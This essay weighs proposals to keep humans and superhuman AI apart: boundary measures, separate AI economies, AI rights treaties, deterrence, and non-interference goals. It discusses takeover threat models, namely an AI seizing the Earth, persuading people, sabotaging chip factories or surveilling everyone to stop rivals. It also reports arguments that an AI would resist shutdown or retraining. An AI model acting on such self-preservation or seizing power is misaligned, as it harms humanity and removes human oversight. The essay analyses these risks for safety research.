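Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the results for different moments, for example by averaging them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is raining outside a house. If the family finds out by looking through the window, the rain affects the window first and the family afterwards, so infiltration is zero. If there is a hole in the roof, the rain also wets the floor directly. Someone who knew everything about the house and its windows could still better predict whether the floor will be wet by learning whether it is raining, so infiltration can be up to one bit.

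This measure is more exact than saying that the levels barely interact, and it treats the two directions separately, which matters when one side is much stronger. But low infiltration would not make humans safe. The measure counts bits regardless of what they do, and one bit could be enough to launch a missile. An AI that talked people into handing over their land would do it through their eyes and ears, which does not count as infiltration. The result also depends on what usually happens, so a town without walls has low infiltration as long as nobody attacks it.

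Critch partly allows for this. He says a living system also needs surroundings that are "sufficiently hospitable", so an AI that respected every boundary but used up the sunlight would still fail his test. He also allows a boundary to open. In his example, two single-celled creatures exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each opens its own through its own decision process. People could similarly ask an AI for medicine without giving up the separation. It is less clear how much their consent would mean if the AI could persuade them to ask for anything.

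### A separate economy for AI

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto consider a boundary made of markets and money. They study economies in which AI agents trade with one another on people's behalf, and classify them by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if someone designs it and emergent if it grows out of people using AI. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the AI economy affect the human economy and vice versa.

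An emergent and fully permeable AI economy is AI taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading for something close to that. They would prefer people to design more of it, partly because of the American stock market crash of May 2010. Prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes, and trading programs are thought to have played a large part. With a permeable boundary, a similar crash among AI agents could spread to people's jobs and savings.

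One way to reduce permeability is to give AI agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. But the agents still have to deal with people and businesses, and Tomašev and colleagues say that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". An advocate of separation would mind this less than they do, because a superhuman AI in space could have its own uses for a sealed economy, even though that economy would be useless to people.

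They also point out that no single actor controls permeability. If a hundred banks refuse to deal with AI agents and one accepts, the agents can reach the other hundred through it. They mention that some separation could arise by itself if humans and AIs found it awkward to trade with each other. This slightly supports telegraph-stego's expectation that two economies will form without anyone designing them. But companies are working hard to make such trade easy, and telegraph-stego's advice that a company choose one economy would be costly to follow while both share the same customers and power stations.

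### Rights, treaties and territory

A third design would divide territory by law. For example, AI might get the asteroids and most of the Sun's light, and humans might get the Earth. The most developed legal proposal that bears on this is Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which argues that present law pushes humans and AIs towards war. A company owns the AI and will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ much from the company's own. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

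They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Some made-up numbers show how it works, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked.

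Salib and Goldstein reject several obvious remedies. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it if it already expects humans to switch it off. A bare right not to be switched off fails because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AI improves, and because it helps one side only at the other's expense. A contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other fails because the injured side would no longer exist to enforce it.

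Their own remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI might sell a cancer cure for computing time, and there could be billions of such deals. Suppose that trade is worth 0.2 a year to each side for as long as peace lasts, and that each side values every year at 90% of the one before. The trade is then worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 in total. With trade included, mutual peace is worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 a side would get from a surprise attack.

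Attacking is still the best response to an attack, though, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If p is the probability that the other side stays peaceful, peace yields 5p on average and attacking yields 4p + (1 − p), so peace is better only if p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses it as a model of humans and AI. The paper also warns anyone who applies such models to superhuman systems that once AI surpasses us, "humans cannot enforce an equilibrium any longer".

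Salib and Goldstein's argument counts against a treaty of separation. A promise to stay off each other's territory is close to the bare rights and the grand contract that they reject. In their model, trade keeps the peace, and a narrow interface would remove most of it. If trade falls to a quarter of its original value, it is worth only 0.5, the payoff from mutual peace is 3.5, and a surprise attack is again the better choice.

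Distance might also make an attack less tempting. If the AI already has plenty of energy in space, taking the Earth might raise its payoff only to 3.2 instead of 4, and a payoff of 3.5 from peace would be enough to prevent war. So an arranged separation could work in this model, but only if it reduces each side's gain from war more than it reduces what the two sides gain from each other.

### What a narrow interface costs

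With a narrow interface, people miss out on help that the AI could give. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. His main subject is how hard it would be to give sensible instructions to an AI that is to us as we are to ants. He assumes that the humans will do as the ants ask, so the ants' problem is deciding what to ask for.

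In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop science, because no ant could have asked for it, and they watch helplessly when a disease kills the colonies. The rules loosen gradually in later memoirs. One group of humans may study disease but is still limited to the old tasks. Another may only give the ants information. It can tell them where food is but can't explain an infection. A third may act on its knowledge as long as ants would recognise the action, so it leads infected ants away from the others, but it may not use an antifungal drug, and the fungus still spreads.

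The opposite mistake is worse. In the second memoir, the humans can do what they like, and they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the colonies, and kill them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants can't object because they don't know what an anteater farm is.

The sixth memoir comes closest to a separation of levels. Humans have laboratories on Mars and are expanding through the galaxy, while the ants live on Earth in anthills that nobody may alter. But the humans do all this for the ants. They prevent new diseases, are starting to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth when the Sun changes. The ants are safe because a whole civilisation is devoted to them, but Conitzer still wonders whether they might have liked to see other planets.

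The comparison with ants may exaggerate the difficulty. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could understand its proposals with enough time and help. Unlike ants, humans can at least ask for "a cure for this disease, tested in the usual way". But any interface that admits only what people can check still keeps out helpful proposals they can't check, along with harmful ones.

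A rough calculation suggests that people might have good reason to accept a narrow interface. Cancer kills around ten million people a year. If the interface delayed a cure by ten years, up to a hundred million more people could die, or about 1.2% of the world's population. It would still save more lives than were lost to the delay if it reduced the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 1.2 percentage points. But a patient who expects to die next year would probably not accept the delay, and neither would a government whose rival was getting new drugs and weapons from AI.

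Groups that limit technology tend to make exceptions for medicine. The Amish don't own cars or use mains electricity, but most of them will go to a hospital. They can rely on hospitals run by the society around them, whereas a human world that cut itself off from AI would have to run its own. *What Success Might Look Like* sketches a future in which people direct superintelligent AIs. In that future, much of the population fears AI and wishes it had never come, but uses it anyway, much as people today complain about smartphones and keep them.

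### Living without AI after relying on it

Never adopting a technology is also much easier than giving it up. Roughly half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. People lived without it until the twentieth century, but there were fewer than two billion of them, and losing it now would cause a famine. If AI comes to run farms, hospitals and power grids, its departure could be a disaster even if it harmed nobody in leaving.

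People could prepare for this, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. They could keep some hospitals and power stations that work without AI, and train enough engineers to run the rest in an emergency. This would be expensive, and whoever paid for it would be at a disadvantage against competitors who didn't. In *What To Do*, telegraph-stego mostly gives the opposite advice, that individuals should stop perfecting skills such as writing code and drafting documents, and rearrange their work so that AI does 80% of it. telegraph-stego also wants people to learn about energy and robotics and to get better at checking results, which would help. But someone who has handed over most of the work for twenty years may no longer be able to check it.

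*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people who rely on AI could lose their influence as well as their skills. Companies currently need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and some degree of consent, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these institutions serve human interests largely because of this need. As AI takes over the work, institutions can do without people, and those that keep people on for the people's own benefit lose ground to those that don't.

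The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, and a state that lives on taxes from AI has less to fear from its voters. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and people may be choosing what looks best to them at every step. Income tax and social contributions make up around half of government revenue in rich countries, so who pays for the state could change a lot. Governments that don't depend on their people's work can be less accountable to them, as in some oil states, but Norway's government, which had strong democratic institutions before the country found oil, has stayed accountable.

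Critics of the paper, including Ryan Greenblatt, doubt that this would happen if each AI did what its user wanted. People could ask their AIs whether they were losing control and what to do about it, and the AIs would tell them. The best reply is that a company may still have to automate to survive, even if it knows where the race is heading. But people do sometimes agree to stop harmful races, and better advice should make that easier.

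Another criticism is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners in most democracies do well because they vote and own property, and humans could own the AI companies in the same way. This seems partly right, but pensioners live among workers who expect to be old one day, and AIs will not become human. A further objection is that a few owners might gain while most people lose. The danger would then be an old-fashioned concentration of power, which calls for different remedies. And if AIs don't do what their users want, a sudden takeover may come before the slow decline has gone very far.

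For separation, the order of events matters more than which of these critics is right. An economy closed to AI would still need people, so low permeability would directly remedy the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But someone would have to close it while governments still answer to people and people can still do the work, which is also when AI is most useful to them and least obviously a threat.

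### Who enforces the boundary?

Critch's first essay explains why a boundary is worth only as much as whatever protects it. Theories of bargaining usually assume that each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, h and a are the two sides' shares, d_h and d_a are their fallbacks, and they choose the division that maximises:

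(h − d_h)(a − d_a)

With a fixed total of 100, each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. If humans can always go home to an undisturbed Earth worth 40, and the AI's fallback is 20, humans get 60 and the AI gets 40. If the AI can take the Earth, the human fallback might be 0 and the AI's 80, so humans get 10 and the AI gets 90. As Critch says in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, a fallback needs protection from what happens in the negotiation. A person usually has a home to walk away to because walls, neighbours and the police protect it.

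If humans are to protect the Earth themselves, they need enough power to make a war not worth starting for a stronger party, even if they couldn't win it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses Δ for what an AI would gain by fighting instead of cooperating. In its model, peace is stable only if Δ is below zero. Otherwise, humans can expect betrayal and do best to shut the AI down first.

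Suppose the AI would gain 10 by taking the Earth, but humans have a 30% chance of destroying equipment worth 50 to it. Its expected net gain is then Δ = 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5, so it leaves the Earth alone. If it finds a way to cut that chance to 10%, Δ rises to +5. A superhuman AI would probably look for a way, and people might not know when it had succeeded, because they can verify only so much about such a system. Separation is also supposed to move the AI further away, which weakens deterrence because humans can only threaten equipment within their reach.

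The AI could keep the boundary instead. India keeps a similar one around North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. The inhabitants drive visitors away with arrows, but arrows would not stop the Indian navy. The islanders are left alone because India forbids anyone to approach and patrols the surrounding water, partly to protect them from diseases to which they have no immunity. In 2018 an American missionary paid fishermen to take him there anyway, and the islanders killed him. India kept the ban and did not send in the army.

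This is evidence that a much stronger society can maintain a boundary for a weaker one, even when this has some drawbacks for the stronger one. But Indians chose to do so because they cared what happened to the islanders, and many other governments with the same advantage have taken weaker societies' land. An AI would have to want to stay on its side of such a boundary and stop other AIs from crossing it, and keep wanting this as it changed, so separation would still require alignment, though with a narrower goal.

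A third possibility is that rival AIs would stop any one AI from taking the Earth. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract in which every AI has an inalienable right to own its weights and the computers it needs, and argues that AIs would value the contract as protection from one another. If taking human property weakened a rule that every AI relied on, every AI might have a reason to respect human property.

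Human history gives this some support. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none of them wanted another to have it, and the guarantee held for 75 years, until Germany invaded. But in the eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance between themselves by dividing up Poland. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European states agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without inviting any African ruler. In Poland and Africa, the strong respected one another's claims and shared out what belonged to the weak, and no contradiction in their rules stopped them.

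So a balance between AIs protects humans only if something makes humans part of it. Humans might own something that each AI wants to keep from the others, as Belgium did, but that would make the Earth valuable to the AIs and undo the argument that they would ignore it. In *What Success Might Look Like*, AIs from different companies check one another's work, and another AI would probably catch a deceptive AI that no human could. This is a good arrangement if people can achieve it, but it depends on alignment. It works in the sketch because people have trained nearly all the powerful AIs to follow a common set of human-made rules.

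### Humans can build another AI

Even an indifferent AI with no use for the Earth might interfere with humans to stop them from building a rival. *Against Coercion* mentions that an AI might go further and replace human civilisation with a digital copy, which would let it keep whatever it needed from humanity without the risk and expense. Milder measures would also break a boundary, such as sabotaging chip factories or reading everyone's messages to find out who was working on a rival.

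Humans could offer to stop building such systems and let the AI check. At first the inspections might be fairly unobtrusive, because training a leading model takes a great deal of electricity and a huge number of specialised chips, which few factories make. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the number of chips needed for a given system halves every year, one that needs 100,000 today will need about 100 in ten years, which would fit in an ordinary office. The inspectors would then have to look inside offices, and perhaps eventually homes, to be sure that nobody was building a rival.

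A narrow interface strengthens the temptation to build another superhuman AI. If people knew that an AI in space could cure their children but would not talk to them, they would have a strong reason to build one that would. Trade would reduce this temptation, as would an AI that helped on request. A boundary that lets nothing through gives people the most reason to build the rival that the first AI fears, even though it looks the safest, so an AI that wanted to be left alone might do better to keep some contact with people.

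### Is "leave humans alone" an easier goal?

An advocate can accept all this and still defend arranged separation by arguing that, if an AI has to want something, "leave humans alone" is much easier to specify than "do what humans want". Nobody has managed to write down what humans want, partly because they want different things, and nobody could grant everyone's wishes. But a person can respect everyone's right not to be killed just by staying at home.

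*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes keeping an AI's positive goals separate from its safety constraints, and basing the constraints on negative rights, which are rights not to have certain things done to you. Critch adds a reason to expect AIs to understand such a goal. He thinks preserving boundaries has a more objective meaning than most preferences, because different observers can measure the flow of information and agree on the result. He also suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge among living systems in general, though in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he calls this speculation and hopes someone can turn it into a theorem.

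This reply has some merit. An AI that leaves humans alone when it should have helped puts them roughly where they would have been without it, provided they haven't come to depend on it, while one that tries to give them what they want and gets it wrong could do almost anything to them. If developers can give a superhuman AI only one simple goal, non-interference is a better candidate than most.

Keeping the two levels apart stops being simple in unusual cases. Suppose an asteroid ten kilometres wide is due to hit the Earth in thirty years. Changing its speed by one centimetre per second now would shift it by about 9,500 kilometres over that time, which is more than the Earth's radius of 6,370 kilometres, so it would miss. The AI could do this with almost no effort. An AI that strictly left humans alone would let the asteroid hit, and most people would not call that a success.

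An AI that mined a harmless asteroid could also accidentally push it by one centimetre per second and put it on course for the Earth. Presumably the AI would then have to fix this, because it caused the problem. But by then it would have been moving things around the solar system for decades, slightly changing the paths of many asteroids. To leave humans alone, it would need to know what would have happened to them if it had never existed, and to decide how much of the difference counted as interference.

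One could add an exception requiring the AI to prevent human extinction. That would cover the asteroid, but it might also cover nuclear war, and the surest way to prevent nuclear war is to take away everyone's nuclear weapons. It could also cover dangerous research on viruses. An AI that was meant to leave the Earth alone could end up governing it, because it would have to judge which human activities were too risky.

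Requests for help are just as difficult. If parents ask an AI to cure their dying daughter, helping her seems compatible with respecting human boundaries, because they have invited the AI to step in. But if a government asks for help against rebels, the rebels haven't agreed, and the government may describe them as a disease too. Allowing the AI to help only when nobody else is affected would exclude most vaccines and nearly all inventions. Forbidding all help would be a clear rule, but it would let the girl die even if the AI could cure her.

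The goal of leaving humans alone doesn't even settle where humans may go. Some people would like to live on Mars, as Conitzer's ants might have if they had known about it. If an AI that had agreed to leave the Earth alone had already built on Mars, it would have to decide whether asking the settlers to turn back was interference. "Leave humans alone" is clear while the AI and humans have little to do with each other, but in a case like this the AI needs to know what humans want, or at least which humans to ask.

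The hardest case is a group of people building another superhuman AI that won't leave anybody alone. If the existing AI does nothing, the new one will decide what happens to humanity. Stopping the group means interfering with some humans to protect the rest, and the existing AI will have to keep watching because they can try again.
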